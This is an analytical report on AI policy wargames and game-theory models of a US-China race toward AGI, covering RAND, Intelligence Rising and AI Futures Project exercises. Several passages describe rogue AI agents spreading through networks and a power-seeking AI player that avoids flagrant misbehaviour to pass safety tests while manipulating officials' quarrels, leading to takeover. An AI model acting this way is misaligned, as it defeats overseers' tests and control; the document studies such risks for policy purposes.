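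Players thought the right policy towards China depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States and China would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They did not think the government could prepare to fight China and work closely with it in the same week.

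A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why they were so eager to identify the attacker. Suppose that mobilising against an innocent China would do three times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one. The two mistakes carry equal expected harm when China's guilt is 75% likely, since

0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

Cooperation is the better choice below 75%, and mobilisation is better above it. Early evidence about a cyberattack could easily leave officials with estimates on both sides of that threshold, and waiting for better evidence gives a rogue AI more time to spread. Players in every session therefore suggested that the government invest in ways to trace AI attacks quickly. They also listed measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

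Once they knew the cause, players in all four sessions said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted diplomatic plans ready to use, because nobody could negotiate arrangements from scratch in the time available.

A back channel might fail during the crisis it was set up for. Players in one session pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and asked for secure equipment to be kept in reserve. A hotline to Beijing would need the same protection at both ends. Each government would also need to be sure it was talking to the other and not to an AI imitating it.

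Needing China's help did not make players trust it much more. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was distracted. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The more drastic options would be hard to carry out without alarming other governments, which is another reason to have a channel for explaining them.

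None of the capabilities and playbooks in the report is a joint limit on AI development. Some players in every session instead wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI through the crisis, because they expected to need it for cyberdefence. In RAND's set of eight futures, an AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI, but these players, faced with an AI that was seizing factories, asked for a phone line and better defences. The exercise covered only their immediate response, so they might have supported a limit later.

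### Viral Uplift: monitoring and medicine

RAND ran its Viral Uplift exercise ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI helped to design, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

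Players argued over whether AI had made biological weapons somewhat easier to build or had changed the problem completely. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and how much to burden science and business for the sake of protection. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance, or watching for unusual outbreaks to give doctors and officials early warning. They also wanted to track the spread of dangerous capabilities and improve intelligence work.

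RAND's main findings from this scenario contain no proposal for an agreement with China, even though a race by several states for the same weapon is the classic case for a nonproliferation regime. One possible reason is that an agreement helps a country only if its rivals comply, while surveillance and medicines help whatever rivals do. Another, from ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), is that containing advanced AI is probably infeasible. If players believed this, they had little reason to spend their two hours on a containment treaty.

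| Scenario | Sessions | Source of danger | Players' position on China | Form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI | Divided between countering China and seeking an understanding | An "entente" that costs the US some of its advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents that nobody controls | All four groups wanted to cooperate once they knew the cause | A back channel; joint action to lock down networks |
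| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI, and a race for similar weapons | No proposal in the main findings | Monitoring of proliferation, which needs no deal with China |

Players agreed most readily on a back channel, the least demanding form of cooperation. It reveals few secrets and doesn't slow anyone's research, so hawks and doves can both support it. Players were divided over an entente, which requires the United States to give something up. None of the three scenarios addresses how useful a back channel would be as a first step towards a limit.

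### A meeting without the other side

Everyone in the Day After exercises advises the same president, and nobody plays China, which appears only in the briefing and in the players' assumptions. When the players in Robot Insurgency decided to contact Beijing, nobody could respond for China by refusing, asking for a concession on Taiwan, or demanding that American companies stop training new models in return for its help. RAND also has a two-player game, Breakwater, which is separate from this series.

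The script also limits what a session can show about the players' choices. A group that decides to threaten China in the first turn of Robot Insurgency and a group that decides to cooperate both learn a week later that rogue agents were responsible. Neither finds out whether a threat would have started a war or an early phone call would have contained the agents.

The script makes cooperation easier by having investigators establish that a rogue AI is to blame, a finding the players can rely on. In a real crisis, American officials might be sure of the cause while Chinese officials suspected a trick, as Chinese leaders do in *AI 2027* when American diplomats warn them about their own AI. A back channel helps governments exchange evidence, but they may still not believe it.

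In two hours, a committee can agree to talk to China but doesn't have time to decide what to say. Split among a dozen players, that gives each ten minutes to speak, less the time spent on briefings. A player who recommends an entente never has to specify how many months of America's lead to give up, or which data centres Chinese inspectors may enter. *AI 2040* takes 90 pages to describe such terms, and its critics still found gaps.

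### Who was in the room

Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former American government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In one session, all 11 players were current or former officials. In another, 11 of the 12 were analysts, most of them junior. Both groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI, which suggests that the idea appeals to more than think-tank researchers.

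Four sessions are still very few. If only 70% of such groups would call for cooperation, all four would do so about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The players were also not typical cabinet members. RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy or might be affected by it, and added others who had shown an interest in AI or whom its experts recommended. Such people are probably more willing than most politicians to believe a report that an AI has gone rogue, whereas an actual Principals Committee would include some members who had never considered the possibility.

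Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say that the list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They concede that it's unclear how people might lose control of an AI, and say they chose the scenario because the danger could be very large. They also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. RAND analysts identified the main issues from written notes, so a finding that "participants" wanted something doesn't mean that everyone present did.

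RAND plans to look for trends across many more sessions before judging which policies are best. Future versions may give players capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as quick attribution of an attack, or may give them a ready-made playbook to criticise. The exercises would also be a good way to test a back channel. RAND could give one group a working hotline with an expert on China at the other end, leave another group without one, and compare the two groups' advice to the president.

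The players in Robot Insurgency all took government roles, but they noted that much of the expertise they needed was in private companies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks that governments are unlikely to manage in time.

### Exercises run by governments

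The White House held its own exercise in 2022. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, brought several agencies together to plan for an AI arms race with China. The possible outcomes ranged from trade wars to armed conflict and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials considered a deal.

Sullivan did reveal, in a January 2026 interview for The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, that every scenario assumed the United States would keep its export controls on advanced chips. President Trump has since let Nvidia sell its second-most powerful chip, the H200, to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Sullivan had expected continuity because the first Trump administration had pursued a similar policy, and he wondered whether the omission was "a failure of imagination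 on my part". RAND runs the same risk when it tells players to assume that politics will stay much as it is, which keeps a session simple but rules out policy changes that could make a deal possible or wreck one.

Sullivan's own views show that the two camps in Two Moonshots are closer than they look. He wants strict chip controls to preserve America's lead, but in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) he also argues that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. He cites Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement in November 2024 that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government can compete on chips and talk about accidents at the same time, although the players in Robot Insurgency doubted that one could mobilise against China and cooperate with it within a single week.

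Other official exercises have dealt with narrower threats. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held the federal government's first AI attack simulation with technology companies, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CISA kept the simulated incident secret, but an official told Axios that it reflected threats the agency was already seeing (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The government was practicing cooperation with its own country's companies, which any deal with China would also require.

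The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in a European version of RAND's series with RAND Europe and Mila, a Canadian research institute. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three sessions played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the government, for cyberattacks. The government's backing gave it some influence over the fix, but it lost that influence when a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The officials also debated whether to share information with potential adversaries, which may be a more realistic decision for a middle-sized country than whether to offer China a treaty.

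CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent chose its own moves. It attacked the private contractors that move American military supplies, then switched to corrupting the data in cargo-scheduling software when the lawmakers' defences left a gap. Defense One (2026), covering a Taiwan-crisis exercise for lawmakers that month, quoted Representative Michael McCaul as saying that China was only "three to five months behind" in AI. An opponent that adapts is an improvement on a fixed script, but this one's role was to attack supply lines, and the lawmakers had no chance to learn what would make Beijing stop.

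## Games in which people play the rival powers

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players could recommend a deal with China, but no one played China and could reject it. In a wargame with rival teams, someone does play China, so both sides must accept any agreement, and it must then withstand their attempts to evade it. Players of Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018, seldom agreed to slow AI down, and when they did, at least one of them usually cheated. Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's game ended in opposite ways, one after the US government pushed for a pause and the other after China did.

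### Intelligence Rising: four teams and a technology tree

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began with an unstructured role-play in 2017, developed it into Intelligence Rising the next year and gave it fixed rules in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as having four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

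Each turn covers two years. A team chooses any two actions it can think of, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a blockade of Taiwan, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. All four teams commit to their choices before learning the others', and the facilitator then works out the results. Whether an action succeeds depends on the facilitator's judgement, dice, and the team's scores for military strength, cyber power, influence and money.

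Teams may keep their moves secret, so a company can promise in public not to train more capable AI until the safety research is finished, but carry on training it in private.

Technology advances along a tree with two branches, one for language and knowledge of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The fourth and last level leads to AGI or to an equally powerful collection of separate AI services. The designers class both as "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New products developed before then cause problems such as disinformation and unemployment. If players neglect these problems, a score for global stability can fall from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

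A team that completes the last step rolls dice to find out whether its AI is safe. If several teams complete it on the same turn, which happens often, each rolls separately, and one failure gives everyone a bad ending. If each AI has a 70% chance of being safe, humanity's chance of avoiding that ending is 70% with one AI but only about 34% with three (0.7³), so the rules give players a reason to combine their projects.

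### How often players raced

The facilitators' study covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, or almost 200 hours of play. The three people who ran them had all helped design the game. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. For the study, each reread their own reports and listed lessons alone. Then a fourth author, who had run none of the games, led a session in which the three grouped their lists into common themes. They had been swapping lessons for years, so the lists were not really independent. This method is also why the findings are mostly given in words like "most" and "few" rather than as counts.

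| What happened in Intelligence Rising | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments competed through their companies | Most games |
| Governments competed directly, usually after taking over companies | A large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
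| Players agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly | Few games |
| A team held back its finished AI because of safety worries | Never |

The attacks by the trailing side worried the facilitators most. Players who expected a rival to deploy the decisive AI within a turn felt justified in striking first, because they had no assurance that their government would survive. Some of these attacks wrecked games in which the leader had done careful safety work. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the game's developers had grown more concerned about this danger.

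The last row is striking because many players came from AI safety, and in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team the choice to wait. Players were more willing to pause before anyone had AGI, and the facilitators found that such pauses often prevented a catastrophe. A limit may be easier to accept at that stage than after one side has built AGI and fears that the other is a turn behind.

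### Late deals and secret defections

When players portrayed the American and Chinese leaders more realistically, races often led to negotiations near the end of the game. Most of these negotiations failed because the teams ran out of time to find terms that suited both governments. Some teams signed hasty agreements, but often one side broke the agreement in the final minutes and set off a cyber or military conflict.

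In games with a treaty to slow AI down, the facilitator can test the treaty with a "defection check". Each party states in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat, and cheating is harder if the players have put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party cheats, typically a team with a lot of research capacity.

That result sounds worse than it is, because the check covers every party to the treaty. If four teams sign and each has an 84% chance of complying, all four comply only half the time:

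0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50.

Even when each party is fairly reliable, the chance that at least one breaks the treaty can therefore be more than half. If a deal depended only on the two governments, and each kept it 84% of the time, it would hold about 71% of the time. In the games, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, so part of Washington's verification problem was domestic.

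The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed a treaty with rigorous verification. Joint safety research also helped, as did a government taking control of its companies, since fewer parties then had to agree. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, but that alone didn't secure a good ending. Even when everyone kept a treaty, the players had to roll dice to determine whether the AI was safe.

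The facilitators came to think it was critical for an agreement to guarantee that both democratic and authoritarian governments could keep their independence, whoever built the decisive AI. This guarantee would remove the main reason for a last-minute attack. It resembles the non-interference that Aschenbrenner would offer China and has the same commitment problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a credible guarantee would need technical measures inside the AI and outside checks that developers had installed them. Rival states have never cooperated that closely on their most sensitive technology.

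American elections also caused trouble. Every second turn, a dice roll decides who wins the presidency, with some allowance for events such as unemployment or foreign interference. Facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually did great damage to trust and existing agreements. This result reflects the players as much as the parties, because even Americans were bad at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties, and players varied widely in how they portrayed a new Republican president. It is safer to infer that a treaty has to survive at least one change of government, and that players seldom designed theirs to do so.

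### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when China is running a stolen copy of an American AI that writes code better than any person. The team doubts that AI companies will be secure enough by then to prevent such a theft.

Players act as governments, AI companies and others, and one person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Adler describes playing the AI. Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. Adler began by rolling dice. In the project's games, the AI player draws the AI's goals at random, and they may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture.

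Adler points out that a human player's plans are probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. This makes AI less dangerous in the game than it might be in reality. But players have to assume some abilities that nobody can act out, such as superhuman persuasion, and they may overestimate them.

Hundreds of people played in the exercises that informed *AI 2027*. The story drew on the games for ideas about what officials and companies might do after the theft, and the games took their opening position from the story. Players often make deals like the story's treaty between AIs, but this is limited evidence that such a treaty is plausible, because the games share the scenario's premises and players who have read *AI 2027* may be copying it.

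### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

In one session, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, which is roughly the approach in *AI 2040*. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In another session, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and it regarded both an AI takeover and American dominance as unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected the real companies and governments to act, and this time the AIs won easily.

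Someone who played in both sessions attributed the difference to leverage, which depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI, and China would probably lose whether or not the Americans kept control. So when Washington proposed a pause, Beijing would accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. It drafted a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the Americans.

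In "Optimal China" the position was reversed, and Beijing had nothing Washington wanted. It could do better safety research than the Americans and put all its resources into catching up on compute, but neither mattered to the American government or the leading company because they weren't worried about a takeover. The General Secretary's concessions in *AI 2027* fail for much the same reason.

The AI in this session was harder to recognise as a threat than a plainly hostile one. It sought power but accepted some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided. It gained influence by advising important people and exploiting their quarrels. The lack of an agreement helped it because the governments remained rivals and had more quarrels it could exploit.

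Kokotajlo thought China could have been more aggressive, and it might have done better that way. One bolder approach that nobody has yet tried properly is to press for a deal early. The session began only about nine months before superintelligence, and each round covered a few months, so there were very few rounds for diplomacy.

An event during the game also suggests that leverage can shift. Conventionally armed missiles destroyed much of the world's compute, which immediately made Taiwan, the main source of new chips, more valuable. For example, if the world had 100 units of compute and Taiwan supplied 3 more each month, losing 70 units would raise Taiwan's monthly output from 3% of the world's stock to 10%. If China could blockade the island, it would then have much more bargaining power.

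These are only two anecdotes, however, and the sessions may have differed in the players' skill and the goals the AI player drew, as well as in which government was cautious. If humans won half of all games no matter which government was cautious, a win in the first session and a defeat in the second would still occur a quarter of the time. The project's games that open with an informal understanding between the two countries are consistent with the first result, but in those games Washington is willing to deal before play begins. None of this evidence shows how an unwilling American president might change his mind.

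### How the rules set the payoffs

RAND's Breakwater has only two players, each running a rival AI power. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, analyses a similar contest between the United States and China mathematically and shows that the results can depend heavily on what the designer counts.

The paper starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation would give the two countries the highest economic growth, but each sabotages the other. The paper then adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The result changes only when the paper adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI.

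The invented scores in the table show how this can happen. In the second row, any sabotage also exposes both countries to a danger that lowers each one's score by 2 points.

| | Both cooperate | One sabotages the other | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 each | Attacker 4, victim 1 | 2 each |
| Shared danger | 3 each | Attacker 2, victim −1 | 0 each |

Without the shared danger, a country scores higher by sabotaging its rival, whether the rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages too (2 instead of 1). With the danger, sabotaging a cooperative rival lowers a country's score from 3 to 2, so cooperation can last. Mutual sabotage can also last, because a country that stops first falls from 0 to −1. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes talks, inspections and a record of kept promises useful.

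The designers of Intelligence Rising made choices of this kind when they wrote the victory conditions. Governments can win by accumulating military, cyber or diplomatic power, and the facilitators observed that players often tried to do so. The scoring therefore causes part of the arms build-up in these games. The dice roll for safety gives players a reason to make agreements, because it makes a shared disaster possible in every game that reaches the last level. A designer who thought alignment was easy would set better odds for that roll, and players would have less reason to sign an agreement.

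Games played by AI models raise the same problem. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed nations with a fierce border dispute. Writing in War on the Rocks, they suggest that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets and not on the models' own dispositions. Their players had no specified goals and could make any move, whereas Payne's earlier experiment gave players goals and a menu of options. League and Dawson ran each of three cases only a few times, so they can't tell which change mattered. The same doubt applies to games with human players, which cost far more to repeat.

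### Who plays, and what they expect

Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 in continental Europe or Singapore, and 8 entirely online. None took place in China. Most players were young, well educated and fairly affluent, and many were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones.

Players' inexperience with the other side may make agreement look easier than it is. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. That exercise wasn't about AI, but a pause would depend on similar signals. If Washington moved AI researchers to a guarded site to protect its models from theft, Beijing might conclude that a secret project had begun. Two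 teams of friends from the same university course are less likely to misread each other so badly.

Players can often guess what the facilitator thinks. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality so that players would take rapid change seriously. (Actual progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had planned.) Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Players who know this may suspect that a verified pause will earn them a better ending.

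If so, the races and broken treaties are more convincing evidence than the successes, because they happened despite the hints. But players lose nothing when the simulated world ends, and some may break a treaty just to see what happens. A real leader considering the same would have more to fear.

The shortage of time also makes diplomacy harder. Negotiating the START treaty took nine years from 1982, whereas players in the AI Futures Project's game have half an hour for everything that happens in a few months. They have time to agree to pause, but not to agree on a list of data centres and inspection rights for each. One would expect agreements made under those conditions to be late, hasty and fragile, although a real intelligence explosion might leave governments nearly as rushed.

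The games are better evidence of how a deal could fail than of how often deals would fail. A company that has publicly signed the treaty could still run a secret project, and negotiators can plan for that whether it happens in 5 games or 25. The counts depend too much on the facilitators, who decide how hard it is to cheat. The counts also exclude games with the "policy tree" added in 2023, which gives players a more developed set of measures for governing AI and might have made agreements easier to reach.

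### Governments without a legislature

The American team in Intelligence Rising is often preoccupied with domestic politics, and before an election it may use its actions only to help its party win. But no team plays the other institutions and groups that shape American policy. The game represents Congress and the courts as an extra dice roll that the American team faces if it tries to nationalise a company. AI becomes the main issue for voters in a presidential election in only a few games, near the end. Small companies enter as sudden shocks rather than players, although the facilitators concede that start-ups have built some of the most important systems. The designers tried adding teams for other actors in early versions, but those without advanced AI of their own, or direct authority over it, had little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

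Leaving these groups out probably makes a deal easier to reach. The two or three people on the American team can accept a treaty and put it into force on the same turn, while a real president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. But it also weakens a pressure that could lead to a deal, since a frightened public in the game has few ways to make a reluctant president negotiate.

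## What brings governments to the table, and when

Most agreements in the scenarios come between late 2027 and 2030. The scenarios differ more in what AI can do by then, how far ahead the United States is, and what makes both governments sign.

| Case | Date of the deal | AI capability at the time | Lead | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 branch of *AI 2027* | December 2027 | Superhuman AI in several hands | US barely ahead | A drone strike and nuclear threats |
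| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | July 2028 | Superintelligence on both sides | US ahead, with far more compute | A bargain between the AIs, which the public welcomes |
| Multipolar World (Centre for Future Generations) | After July 2028 | Large military AI projects | US about to pull far ahead | A blockade of Taiwan and a nuclear threat |
| Diplomacy (Centre for Future Generations) | Early 2029 | A model that its developer can't make safe | Uncertain, as each side fears a secret project | A theft by a rogue AI, then a company's warning |
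| *AI 2040* | 2029 | About a year short of fully automated AI research | Under a year | Shocks from new models, then a president's choice |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2029 | Superintelligence on both sides | US ahead | An arms race that the AIs have stoked |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2029 or 2030 | Superintelligence close or just built | About two years | American certainty of winning |
| Augmented Growth (Government Office for Science) | By 2030 | Roughly AGI | No decisive lead in prospect | Accidents and malicious use |
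| The Corked Bottle (RAND) | Undated | Close to AGI | Several actors in a close race | A large AI malfunction |

The dates cluster partly because the authors share forecasts and advisers. Most of them also put the deal near the point where AI takes over AI research, when politicians can no longer ignore it, which leaves little margin for error. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for fully automated AI research. That estimate implies an even chance that the automation will be complete before 2029, when the president in *AI 2040* makes an offer to China.

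*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a fast race makes agreement easier. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when each government has to guess what the other has. In her view, a faster and more open race would give both the same picture of the risks. Miles Brundage answers that speed itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and have no patience for careful regulation. Both could be right. Governments may agree more easily once they see the danger clearly, but in a fast race they will have very little time left by then.

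### Five kinds of trigger

The triggers in the table fall into five categories: fear of losing the race, evidence that an AI is misaligned, a damaging accident or misuse, public pressure, and a leader's decision to bargain from strength. Several deals have two or more of these triggers.

Those who fear losing the AI race often propose limits, but the leader rarely agrees. China asks for limits in *AI 2027* and in the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race scenario because it is behind, and Washington refuses both times. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals also call for immediate regulation in July 2027, when they realise that they can't keep up, but the president sides with OpenBrain. In Multipolar World and in the 2026 branch of *AI 2027*, the leading country does make a deal, but only under the threat of nuclear war.

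Evidence of misalignment is a weak trigger for negotiations because experts can dispute it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a small group of American officials plans for a rogue AI in August 2027, but they think one is unlikely and worry mainly that it would ally with a foreign power. When Chinese leaders look for a quick fix for their own model in January 2028, hundreds of experts on each side of the Pacific claim to have one, and the leaders pick a fix that sounds good to everyone in the room. In the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, a warning about misalignment does lead to a deal. It is harder to dismiss as alarmism because it comes from the company that built the model and wants governments to ban it.

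Accidents are easier for the public to understand, and writers rely on them heavily. RAND builds an acute crisis into every Day After AGI session, so those exercises can't show whether governments would cooperate without one. A near miss may not be enough to bring governments to the table. In *AI 2027*, an outside tester retrains OpenBrain's new public model on biological weapons data in July 2027 and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The US government thinks terrorists with the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But OpenBrain's safeguards hold, nobody is hurt, and a month later officials would still rather widen their lead than seek a treaty.

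Governments sometimes pursue agreements without an accident to prompt them. In a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), countries work towards an international biosecurity framework through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while major incidents remain rare. The framework is voluntary and doesn't limit AI development, so it requires little of the countries that join.

Public pressure usually changes domestic policy first. In *AI 2027*, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027 and 25% approve. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on winning the AI race. In the March 2028 primaries, every candidate promises some mix of beating China and staying safe. Voters have more influence once a treaty has been proposed. In July 2028, the American and Chinese governments accept a treaty drafted by their AIs. Their reasons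 include public support, unease about the pace of progress, and the AIs' assurance that each side can check on the other.

A leader who bargains from strength doesn't need foreign pressure to offer a deal. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the president makes an offer once victory is certain. The president in *AI 2040* makes one earlier, after several events of the kind Scott Alexander calls "Mythos moments" on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a reference to Anthropic's Mythos models. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then determines what comes next.

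Dave Friedman, a critic of *AI 2040*, thinks the plan gives away too much for Washington to accept. Beijing would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions American politicians are most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Even if both governments fear the same disaster, they can still disagree about which country a deal should leave ahead.

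### Why two frightened governments may still race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a single choice by each of two countries. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to develop AI carefully or to speed up by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of war, misuse or loss of control.

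Speeding up is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, as long as

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by racing, calculated as the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the choice between racing and being careful changes as the danger grows. Suppose first place is worth 100 points and second place 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a racing one. Racing then raises a country's expected score by 0.25 × 80 = 20 points. If each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, a 10% chance of one lowers its expected score by 10. The table gives one country's expected score.

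| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both careful | Races against a careful rival | Careful against a racing rival | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

When the danger is 10%, a country scores higher by racing, whether its rival is careful (70 instead of 60) or races too (50 instead of 30). This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because both countries race and get 50 each, although both would get 60 if they were careful.

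Once the danger passes 20%, a country does better to match its rival, whether the rival is careful or races. Economists call this a coordination game. Mutual caution and a race are both stable outcomes, as in the sabotage game with a shared danger, so even very frightened governments can get stuck in a race.

When the danger is 30%, a government does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to be careful too. When the danger is 50%, that threshold falls to 40%.

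Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger. Racing is harder to avoid if they don't know each other's views. Suppose Washington and Beijing both privately put the danger at 30%, but Washington believes that Beijing puts it at 10%. A government that sees only a 10% danger will race, so Washington expects Beijing to race and does so too. If Washington then secretly learns Beijing's real view through a spy, Beijing still expects Washington to race and has to race as well. To avoid this, each side must know that both see the danger, know that the other knows this, and know that the other knows that too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Secret intelligence can't create it, but two presidents speaking side by side can begin to, if each believes what the other says.

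One assumption makes the model gloomier than it needs to be. The danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that expects its rival to race has no safety reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose each racer separately had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two racers, the chance would be

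1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

If its rival raced, a country would then score 60 − 51 = 9 by racing and 10 by being careful. Being careful would be slightly better whatever the rival did, so a government could slow down without waiting for a deal.

Whether governments choose restraint depends as much on the value of second place as on the danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country reliably destroy a nuclear rival's weapons before they are fired, because the rival can hide them, use decoys or find other ways to deliver them. If so, the loser of the race could still defend itself. Raising the value of second place from 20 points to 60 halves the gain from racing, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger passes 10% instead of 20%. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that governments act on what they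 believe. A president who wrongly thinks that the loser will be conquered will race just as hard.

### Why a deal gets harder as AGI gets closer

In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, each country gains something from ordinary progress, so the prospect of AGI matters less if it is far away.

Take the countries that see a 10% danger, for which racing against a careful rival is worth 10 extra points when AGI arrives. Suppose that in every year without AGI, mutual restraint is worth 2 points more to a country than racing alone, perhaps because of better trade relations and lower military spending. If *g* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, restraint is stable when

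*g* ÷ (1 − *g*) × 10 < 2.

If that chance is 10% a year, the left side is about 1.1 and restraint holds. If it is 30%, the left side is about 4.3 and both countries race. So, with their level of fear unchanged, the two governments could keep a bargain if they expect AGI in about ten years, but not if they expect it in about three.

Threats of retaliation also become less effective. Two countries can agree that if one speeds up, the other will too, and will never slow down again. This deters cheating only if the other side would notice and the cheater would lose many years of cooperation.

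A deal therefore depends on whether the fear of a shared disaster grows faster than the temptation to grab a prize that is nearly within reach. In *AI 2027* the temptation is stronger. *AI 2040* assumes that the fear can be stronger, at least in Washington, about a year before the decisive stage. The model favours an early deal only if countries gain more from restraint than from racing in the years before AGI. If they gain more from racing, as a country whose companies sell the best AI may, the extra years don't help.

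Game theory also suggests that governments might agree on nonproliferation first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* identifies it as the area where shared dangers could make cooperation possible. Two rivals can keep dangerous AI from terrorists while still racing each other.

### The alarms of 2026

Several of the triggers appeared in 2026, earlier than in most of the scenarios. In September, two months after AI employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. These companies were more willing to slow down than the fictional OpenBrain.

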